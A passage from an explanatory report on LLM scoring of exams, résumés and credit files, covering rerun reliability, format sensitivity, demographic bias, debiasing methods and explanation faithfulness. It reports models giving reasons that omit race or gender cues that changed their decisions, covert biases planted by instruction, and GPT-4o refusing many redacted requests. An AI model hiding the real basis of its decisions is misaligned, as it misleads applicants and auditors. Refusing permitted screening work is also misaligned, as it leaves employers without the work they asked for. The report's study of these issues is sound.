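Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, found the same contrast between high coefficients and lower exact agreement. Three models each scored 996 short science answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek's coefficient was .992, but its exact agreement between runs was only .722. GPT's coefficient was .977, with exact agreement of .361. The typical disagreement was small, 0.10 points for DeepSeek and 0.24 for GPT, which matters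 little unless a grade boundary falls between the scores. DeepSeek's .992 is also for the average of three runs. For a single run, which is what most schools would use, its coefficient was .977.

Overall results can hide even more inconsistency. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two AI models' answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts, using a fixed model version at temperature zero. Rerunning the comparison moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (a win for either side or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one side and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Likewise, an employer's monthly pass rate could stay steady while chance decides which borderline applicants pass.

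Yorke also found that reruns changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes when the model gave its verdict without reasoning first. But in one such setup, the model called ties on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% in the standard setup, so it was more consistent partly because it chose a winner less often.

### Few rerun results for résumés and credit files

There is little comparable evidence on résumés and credit files, especially with current models. Roy and colleagues' main results are averages over 20 answers per résumé, which don't show how often the same applicant would have got a different verdict.

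For credit, the best evidence is Han's test with 32 invented financial cases, eight of them credit applications. Claude Haiku 4.5, at temperature zero, changed its usual verdict once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so once in 960, when it referred for review an application it had otherwise clearly approved, citing a single missed payment. Han says these results prove that such changes happen, but warns against reading them as rates. A lender should expect more changes among borderline applications.

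Perfect consistency doesn't make a model useful. Han also gave 32 real credit applications to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at temperature zero. The model produced identical text in every rerun and approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom a conventional scoring model had refused.

### A candidate two points above the cutoff

Verdicts change mostly in close cases. In Yorke's experiment, reruns changed 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of the clearest ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. About 3% of its verdicts on one set of answers changed over five runs, and the average probability for each of those was between 0.4 and 0.6.

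Suppose a candidate's scores average 72 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 3, and the cutoff is 70. If the scores follow a bell curve, each run passes the candidate about 75% of the time. The chance that two runs give different results is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 38%.

Averaging independent runs reduces the noise. The standard deviation of an average of *n* runs is 3 ÷ √*n*, so with nine runs it falls to 1. The table also includes a second candidate, whose scores average 70.5.

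| Runs averaged | Standard deviation | First candidate passes | Two averages disagree: first candidate | Two averages disagree: second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% | 38% | 49% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 91% | 17% | 47% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 98% | 4% | 43% |
| 25 | 0.6 | over 99% | 0.1% | 32% |

Nine runs nearly settle the first case but barely help with the second, which would need 144 runs to reach the same 4%. The calculation assumes that scores vary independently from run to run, which requires a temperature above zero.

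### Averaging can't remove a steady bias

Now suppose the first candidate deserves a 72, but the model takes off 4 points because the résumé uses paragraphs instead of bullet points, so the scores average 68. The candidate still passes 25% of the time on a single run, but only 2% of the time on an average of nine runs, so averaging makes the wrong result almost certain.

Averaging may achieve little, as the exam results show. In all four runs, the model's average mark was between 15.09 and 15.18, about a point below the human markers' 16.18, so averaging the runs left that gap in place. A paper's mark typically differed from the human one by 1.88 to 2.01 points in a single run, and by 1.87 after averaging. To remove the gap, the examiners would have to anchor the marks, as described in the section on student grading.

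### The same facts in a different format

Repeating the same request can't reveal whether a model penalizes a résumé for using paragraphs, because the résumé has the same paragraphs each time. Lin therefore distinguishes *test-retest* reliability, which is consistency across repeats of the same request, from *parallel-forms* reliability, which is consistency across different wordings with the same meaning.

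*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested the second kind. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI prose, and one with the kind of errors software can introduce when extracting text from a file. Automatic checks rejected versions that had lost required facts or gained skills. Six small open models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same occupation.

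Altering the form of both résumés in the same way changed 28.5% to 45.6% of these pairwise decisions, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger candidate most often, in 78.1% of pairs, but still changed 29.6% of its decisions. For Qwen2.5 7B, damage from text extraction changed the most decisions (47.2%) and extra words the fewest (25.2%). Applicants can choose their wording but can't control extraction, which depends on the employer's software.

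These figures count a change from a win to a tie as a flip, and a flip can correct a mistake. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often decisions change when the same prompt is rerun. That baseline can be large. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, only 6.7 percentage points more than the average disagreement between reruns.

The flips can't all be harmless swaps between equally qualified candidates, though. Only about a fifth of the pairs were equally matched, and even if all of those had flipped, the most consistent model would still have changed its decision in roughly one in ten of the unequal pairs. An employer can reduce the problem by converting all résumés to one plain format before scoring, as long as someone checks that no facts were lost in the conversion.

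### What is a person near the cutoff owed?

A single score of 69 against a cutoff of 70 is weak grounds for rejecting someone if the next run might give 73. An institution should at least score close cases again. It can estimate how much a file's score varies between runs by rerunning a few dozen files. If the standard deviation is 3, it might run the model eight more times for everyone whose first score is between 64 and 76.

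The institution should fix the number of runs in advance and use the same number whether a candidate's first score is above or below the cutoff. If it reruns only those who fail and accepts a pass on either run, a candidate whose scores average 68 gets through 44% of the time instead of 25%. Without a fixed number, staff can also rerun a file until they get the answer they want.

It should then report a range. For a nine-run average of 72, two standard deviations either way gives 70 to 74, so a recruiter should not treat this candidate as better than one with a 71. But the range reflects only chance variation between runs, so the candidate who lost 4 points for using paragraphs would get an equally narrow range around 68. Scoring a reformatted version as well would help reveal such a penalty.

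If the range still includes the cutoff, a person should decide, mainly because a person can look for more evidence, for example by asking the applicant for a missing certificate. The section on abstention discusses whether reviewers do this in practice. People are inconsistent too, and Schaus and Ronval cite research in which examiners marked the same work differently depending on what they had just read.

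Lenders can build a review of borderline applicants into their rules. Han updated a conventional credit model with more data, and 23 of 1,937 decisions changed, all for applicants who had been very close to a cutoff. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the refusal line of 0.55. Because Han's rules refer applicants with a risk between 0.45 and 0.55 for review, the result changed from refusal to review. With a single cutoff, it would have changed from refusal to approval.

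How much rechecking is worth doing depends on the stakes. A point either way on a weekly homework mark hardly matters, and a teacher can correct it if the pupil complains. But an entrance exam may decide whether someone can study engineering that year, so it is worth rereading every paper within 2 points of the pass mark.

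## Reducing the effect of names and other cues

The simplest way to stop applicants' names from affecting a model's judgment is to withhold them. Software replaces each name with a code before sending the application to the model, and the employer keeps the list that matches codes to people. Two applications that differ only in the name are then identical except for their codes.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared removing names with instructing models to be fair. The researchers converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's names, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. With names visible, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When an automatic filter replaced every name with a placeholder, almost all of the difference disappeared.

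That result was nearly guaranteed, because the men's and women's versions were now identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with a placeholder, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter, so an employer should count refusals after any such change. A random code might cause fewer refusals, though the researchers didn't test one. The code should also carry no order or meaning, since the label "Candidate A" itself gave an advantage in Rozado's study.

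A model can also remove names and other cues itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that lets a model send a redacted request to a fresh copy of itself to answer. But a Qwen model left race in 7% to 8% of these requests and gender in 10% to 16%. An employer that knows which fields to delete has little reason to rely on the model to do it.

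### What the rest of a résumé gives away

A résumé without a name still contains many clues about the applicant. A graduation year gives an approximate age, and a long break in employment may point to illness or children. Membership in a society for Black engineers reveals race more reliably than most names do.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how much such details matter in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity from the languages alone. The languages did not help it identify gender (0.47), but adding activities raised the score to 0.77, and adding volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.98.

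Eighteen models then compared each version with the original résumé, which had none of these details. The gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Versions suggesting Chinese or white men tended to do best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants worst. In most of the name experiments, recent models instead tended to favour women and minority applicants, so an employer can't assume that the remaining cues favour the same groups as names do.

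The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, and some could be relevant to a job. A robotics club, for example, may be evidence of technical interest. But when only the languages differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

Cues in a résumé's wording are harder to remove than a listed hobby. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to neutral forms. A simple statistical classifier could still tell whether the original name was a man's or a woman's 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for "specialist" that the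 models used more for women. The classifier did little better than chance at telling whether the original name was German or Turkish.

Leininger and colleagues didn't test whether a screening model would act on such clues. The salary experiment by Keita and colleagues suggests that some would, since male wording raised the estimates even under a woman's name. Applicants can avoid part of the problem by leaving their names out when they ask a model to write a résumé.

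Employers can go further by having the model judge a completed checklist of the required qualifications instead of the résumé. An entry such as "Bookkeeping certificate: yes" doesn't reveal the applicant's hobbies or writing style, but the checklist also leaves out any useful evidence that the employer didn't anticipate.

### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction to ignore certain cues takes a minute to write and keeps the whole résumé available. In the mortgage experiments, naming the exact information to ignore sometimes worked better than a general appeal to fairness. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be chance. They tested only one wording, so another might have worked better.

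Instructions can also make matters worse. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested several on two very small models. In hiring decisions, Gemma 2B's measured racial bias more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and its acceptance rate fell by 20 percentage points. Other instructions made Gemma reject everyone, which brought the measured bias to zero, so the gap between groups is not enough to show whether an instruction worked.

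#### When company details bring the gap back

Earlier studies found that simple anti-bias instructions worked well on larger models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether they still work in a realistic request. The study gave each of 111 information technology résumés names that signalled race and gender, then asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every request contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity. In the bare version of the request, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models.

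The researchers then added text that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's text, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest difference in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

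Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause. With Meta's text, having the commercial models reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

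The bare test may have been too easy to pass. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in that test, which left few close decisions that a name could change. With realistic text, Mistral accepted only 40%. But stricter standards can't fully explain the bias, because Gemma-3 27B also became biased while still accepting 83% of applicants.

These experiments covered one occupation and models from 2024 and 2025, and the requests lacked a detailed job description. Newer models may do better, and Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no clear name effect in 2026 models. But the audit used short instructions, so it doesn't show how those models respond to a full screening request. An employer should run its correspondence test on the exact request it plans to use, including the company text and any quota.

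### Editing the model while it reads

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the model's ability to use race and gender. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that moving the activations one way makes the text look more "white" to the model, and moving them the other way makes it look more "Black". The repair has four steps:

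1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction that separates the groups. Rescale it so that numbers that always vary a lot don't dominate.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along that direction, and find the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a real application, move the activations for every token to the midpoint, and leave everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

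If *v* is the list of activations, *u* the direction (with length one) and *b* the midpoint, the edited list is

*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the average for white names lies at 3 and the average for Black names at −1, so the midpoint is 1. A token at 2.5 moves back by 1.5, and a token at −0.5 moves forward by 1.5. Both end up at 1, and the model can no longer tell them apart along that direction. The researchers did the same for gender.

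With the edit, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on a cue that deleting names would miss. The researchers had taken anonymous résumés and added one line listing membership of an alumni technology network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black universities. Although the researchers had derived the edit from other texts, it largely removed this preference, which suggests that the models were reacting to race and not only to the universities' reputations.

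The edit mostly did little harm to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points out of 100, Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. After a cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers.

Acceptance rates changed more. In the realistic test, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that seems unlikely for Gemma, whose rate rose 13.5 points. If a model accepts one group 12 points more often than another group of the same size, raising the second group's rate to match the first raises the average by only 6 points. An employer would have to check the quality of the edited model's choices as well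 as the gap between groups.

It is also unclear how well one edit works across different request formats. Nguyen and Tan used a different method to find where their small models represented race, then replaced each applicant's values there with the average. This cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but sometimes failed when they changed the format of the request. Karvonen and Marks, who used larger models, had better results across formats, so the method or model size may matter.

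An edit also covers only the traits that someone thought to include. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models invented candidates whose race, gender and disability were stated openly. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Removing the race and gender directions would probably not help the disabled candidates.

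Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty more than doubled. This supports Gaebler and colleagues' suggestion that post-training causes the preferences. Part of the growth may come from the models reading more closely, because they also gave qualifications three to five times as much weight after post-training.

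### Do hidden differences matter if the decisions are even?

A model can treat two groups alike and still represent them differently internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann tested this with pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black or white name. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 of 1,500 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

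The researchers then subtracted the average activations for white names from those for Black names. The difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. To test whether it could affect decisions, they took 32 approved applications with white names and added the difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the model's activations as it read them. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned nearly all 32 approvals into refusals, while similar additions in late layers had little effect.

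The effect was lopsided, and pushing refused applications with Black names towards the white average hardly ever produced an approval. In Qwen2.5 14B, however, the push worked best on applications with Black names. Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving coherent answers, so its result shows little.

The original difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produced a push about 40% as large as the activations. Any push that large might undo an approval. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with differences between two sets of names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. A fairer check would have made all the pushes equally large.

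Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a similar mismatch using a different method. They identified a direction in the models that separates experts from novices. Strengthening it raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and weakening it lowered the rate to 25%. Stating a person's race or gender shifted the models along this direction even when the complexity of the models' answers to career questions stayed about the same.

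A model's decision matters more to an applicant than its activations do. If a large test finds equal treatment, a difference in the activations does no harm by itself, as long as the model, the request and the kind of applicant stay the same. A model may also need to know which names are common in which groups for harmless tasks, such as translation.

The hidden difference is a reason to doubt that a model will keep treating people equally when something changes. Tripathy and Buckmann produced large racial gaps with reworded instructions that never mentioned race, and with a small amount of extra training. Those were deliberate attacks, but ordinary company descriptions also brought gaps back in Karvonen and Marks' experiment. Nobody has yet shown that measuring activations can reliably predict which models will fail this way. Karvonen and Marks saw hints of a link but had too few models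 to draw a conclusion. For now, repeating the output test after every change is the better safeguard.

### Who can use which repair

A customer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, can remove details and change the instructions but can't see or edit the activations, so only the developer could apply the internal repair. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can use all three methods, but needs engineers who can find the directions again for each new version and check that the edited model still judges well.

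Employers should therefore start by removing names and other revealing details, which works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. With a closed model, an employer should add an instruction only if its own test shows that the instruction narrows the gap without changing how many people pass or how often the model picks the better applicant. With an open model, an employer should consider editing the model when it can't delete a revealing detail, such as the university that awarded a required degree. None of these methods corrects order effects, so employers still need to score applicants separately or rotate their positions.

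## Explanations: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In Karvonen and Marks' hiring experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even where they changed its decision, so an employer who read only the reasoning would have found no sign of bias.

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the reader needs it for. A rejected applicant wants to correct a mistake, a recruiter wants to check the judgment against the résumé, and an auditor wants to know what caused the model's decision. Suppose a model's explanation for rejecting a payroll applicant is that the résumé lists no bookkeeping certificate. An applicant who has one but forgot to list it can send it in, and the recruiter can quickly confirm the omission. But if the model would have accepted the same résumé under another name, the explanation misleads the auditor.

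Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *incomplete* explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from *unsound* ones, which cite something that didn't. Readers usually can't detect either fault from the text alone, so they have to change the person's application and check whether the answer changes.

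### Influences that the reasons leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues were the first to show that the reasons modern language models state can differ from the real ones. They added text to a question to suggest a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this shifted the models' answers significantly, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

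Turpin and colleagues also used questions about two people who differed in a trait such as age, race or disability. In one question, two women sit on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and is taking notes, while the other has blonde hair and is answering questions confidently. The model must say who knew her material. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, just as two short descriptions don't show whether Helen or Robert is more trustworthy. The models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the trait behind it, as Veldanda (2026) recounts in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*.

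Luo and colleagues reproduce a simple case from later work by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 was asked who was better qualified to be a nurse, a compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with good problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, it favoured the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it favoured the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and traits in about 85% of trials and age in 62% to 72%, but never mentioned gender.

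### Searching for biases nobody suspected

These experiments tested influences that the researchers already had in mind. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might influence a decision, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ in one of these details.
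3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A further model checks whether the reasoning cites the detail. Dismissing it as irrelevant also counts.
5. The procedure reports an unmentioned bias if the detail significantly shifts decisions in one direction and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers applied this to 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications, using seven models from 2025. They found 52 unmentioned biases, counting each way of signalling a trait as a separate bias. The biases shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. All 52 passed a strict test on the paired decisions, though 17 of the separately calculated confidence intervals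 include zero.

The table gives five examples.

| Task and model | Favoured detail | Rise in approvals (points) | Reasoning cited it when the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loan: Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loan: Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Hiring: QwQ-32B | Spanish language skills | 4.0 | 11.8% |
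| Admission: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female name and pronouns | 4.3 | 10.9% |

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausibly high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

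The difference within a single pair like this could still be due to chance, because the model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7. Chance also weakens the 30% rule. Suppose 15% of pairs get different decisions and a detail raises approvals by 4 points, so 9.5% of pairs favour one version and 5.5% the other. If chance changes are equally common in both directions, they account for 11 of the 15 points. A model that cited the detail every time it changed the decision would then cite it in only about 27% of the changed decisions, and the procedure would wrongly flag it. Chance can't explain rates as low as 1.7% or 2.4%, but it makes the rates around 12% less convincing.

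Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure on planted biases by telling Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain traits without admitting it. The procedure detected the bias in 34 of 40 cases.

A model that mentions a trait may still be biased by it. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one racial cue in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often added that such details were irrelevant. Because Grok mentioned these details, the procedure filtered out many of its possible biases. But a model's statement that it ignored race is no better evidence that it did so than an answer that doesn't mention race.

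### What explanations can still predict

A model's explanations contain some information about how it decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether an employee would soon leave a company or whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five other models then predicted each model's answers about similar people, with and without its explanation. With the explanations, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer.

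But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the income task, this happened more often when the similar person had a different education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. The models' explanations apparently did not describe well how they weighed ordinary qualifications, so an explanation can be unfaithful without hiding a prejudice. A rejected applicant gets only one explanation and can learn less from it than an auditor can from several hundred.

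### When the verdict and the reasons disagree

Some faults are visible without an experiment because the model's verdict, its check of each qualification and its reasons contradict one another. Roy and colleagues give examples from résumé screening. One model marked a requirement as not met although the evidence it cited indicated that the applicant met it. Another rejected an applicant, then corrected itself and argued for shortlisting them.

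The researchers' counts only partly support their conclusion that decisions and justifications "often diverge". They compared 2,191 pairs of assessments of the same résumé, one from an ordinary request and one after an attempt to override the verdict. All 93 reversed verdicts came with a new problem in the justification. That was almost inevitable, since the qualifications in the résumé hadn't changed and a reversed verdict had to conflict with either the résumé or the checks. When the verdict stayed the same, only 8 of 2,098 assessments (0.4%) had a new problem. Because the researchers counted only new problems, the figures don't show how often ordinary assessments contradict themselves.

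Employers can catch the most obvious contradictions with ordinary software that compares the verdict with the checks. They should also record exceptions separately. If a manager waives the bookkeeping certificate, the entry should remain "not met", with the waiver noted beside it. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether the applicant had the certificate.

### Résumé summaries under different names

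Many recruiters read a model's summary before the résumé, or instead of it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four older models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés, each matched with real job advertisements. Every résumé appeared under eight names, for men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant suited the job. The summaries almost never included the applicant's name.

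On average, the summaries hardly varied with the name. They differed between groups by less than one token per sentence in length and by less than 0.01 in tone, on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger differences appeared in a minority of the evaluative sentences, mainly those by the three open models. For one chief executive's job, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. An automatic measure of how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. Many readers would see a smaller difference, so the measure may exaggerate it.

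Averages hid these cases because most summaries barely changed, and among the large shifts, a name that strengthened one applicant's summary could weaken another's. To see whether this affected hiring decisions, the researchers had two models score applicants from 1 to 10 using Gemma's summaries. The table shows how much the scores varied across the eight names.

| Scoring model | What it read | Applicants with scores at least 2 points apart | Pairs of names on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6 |
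|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models scored the résumés directly, some groups did consistently better than others. When they scored only the evaluative sentence, this pattern almost disappeared, so an audit that compared group averages would have found little wrong. But the same applicant became more likely to pass under one name and fail under another. Results from full summaries were about as stable overall as results from résumés, which suggests that the factual sentences reduced this instability.

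Some of these differences would have appeared without any change of name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the evaluative sentence varied unusually between names, it also varied unusually when the researchers reran the request with the same name. An employer can therefore find most of the fragile summaries by generating each one twice, without knowing anyone's race or sex. The employer can also ask the model for only the facts, with no evaluative sentence.

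Any comparison of explanations needs a rerun of the same prompt to measure how much they vary by chance. Veldanda gave five models a decision to explain and found that explanations under two different names differed in length by an average of 30 words. But this average ignores which explanation was longer, so even random variation adds to it.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

A model's stated reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first, and asking for them first tends to improve the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models became less consistent when they had to answer without explaining first.

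*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compares different ways of asking models for reasons. Five small models judged pairs of summaries with the same content, so the right answer was a tie. When the models gave a verdict followed by a brief explanation, they almost never called a tie. When they had to quote evidence for each criterion, score the summaries from those notes alone and then decide, they called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases. The models were also shown false labels for who had written each summary, then the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when giving a brief explanation, but only 5% to 22% when quoting evidence.

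Naming the criteria without requiring quotations worked less well. It produced many more ties than the brief explanation, but made the models more likely to favour a padded summary. The printed prompt for this method still put the verdict before the explanation, which may be part of the reason. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and the models judged texts rather than people.

Some software reads the verdict from the first token of the answer because this takes little compute. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs in which the model hadn't started its answer with a verdict. Verdicts forced from the first token flipped in 89.7% of these pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two items, compared with 47.5% when the model was allowed to finish its answer. In up to 5.5% of pairs, a model started with one verdict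 but then reasoned its way to the other.

Even when a model writes its reasons before its judgment, those reasons may not have determined the judgment. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used models' activations to predict whether the models would use a software tool, sometimes before the models had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to change the decision, the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes similar results for models answering questions, and some of their reasoning relied on false premises.

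*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a counterexample, a model that decides when to intervene in a conversation. When it answered without reasoning, researchers could predict its decision in advance from its activations with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it reasoned first, the score was only 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation's text alone, so the decision seems to have formed while the model was writing. An employer should therefore ask for reasons before the verdict, because they can improve it, but can't assume that they caused it.

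### An explanation that a reviewer can check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to adopt a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. But explanations can also help people notice errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test. When the model was wrong, those who saw its explanation got the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. Unlike those questions, a paragraph about an applicant's "fit" doesn't contain everything a reader needs to check the reasoning.

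An employer can make hiring explanations easier to check by requiring the same entries for every applicant:

1. The requirement, worded so that evidence can settle it. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) treats a request that nobody can check against evidence as not yet a proper requirement.
2. The exact words in the résumé that bear on the requirement, and where they appear.
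3. A result of "met", "not met" or "unclear".
4. The verdict, which follows from the results by a written rule.

As with essay marks, the model should judge each requirement in a separate request, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also does, to limit how much its judgment of one affects the others. If ordinary software then applies the written rule to the results, those results are the real reasons for the verdict, because the software uses nothing else. A person's name could still influence whether the model marks weak evidence as "met" or "unclear", but a reviewer can check that mark against the quotation. In the earlier checklist test, models often overlooked missing qualifications, so "met" without a quotation should count as "unclear".

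Suppose the payroll job also requires accurate work with figures, and a model returns these entries for an applicant:

| Requirement | Words quoted from the résumé | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping certificate | "Certificate in Bookkeeping, 2021" | Met |
| Two years' payroll experience | "Payroll assistant, 2022 to 2026" | Met |
| Accurate work with figures | "Career break, January to June 2025" | Not met |

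The employer's rule rejects anyone who fails a requirement. Software finds all three quotations in the résumé, so it flags nothing. But the reviewer sees that the quoted career break is not evidence of inaccurate work. Nothing else in the résumé settles the question, so she changes the result to "unclear" and invites the applicant to take a short test with figures. If the model had written only that the applicant "has not demonstrated sustained accuracy", she would have had no quotation to check.

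The correction helps this applicant but doesn't show whether career breaks count against other applicants. To find out, a tester can delete the break from a few dozen résumés and run both versions several times.

Luo and colleagues automate a related repair. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation didn't cite, and then, in a new conversation, the first model judges what remains. In the janitor's loan application, this would remove his ethnicity. In tests on questions about people, the repair cut the number of hidden influences for one model from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce them for a smaller model, which cited different facts each time. The repair also keeps any irrelevant fact that the model cites, so it wouldn't have helped the payroll applicant.

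## When to abstain and when to add a caveat

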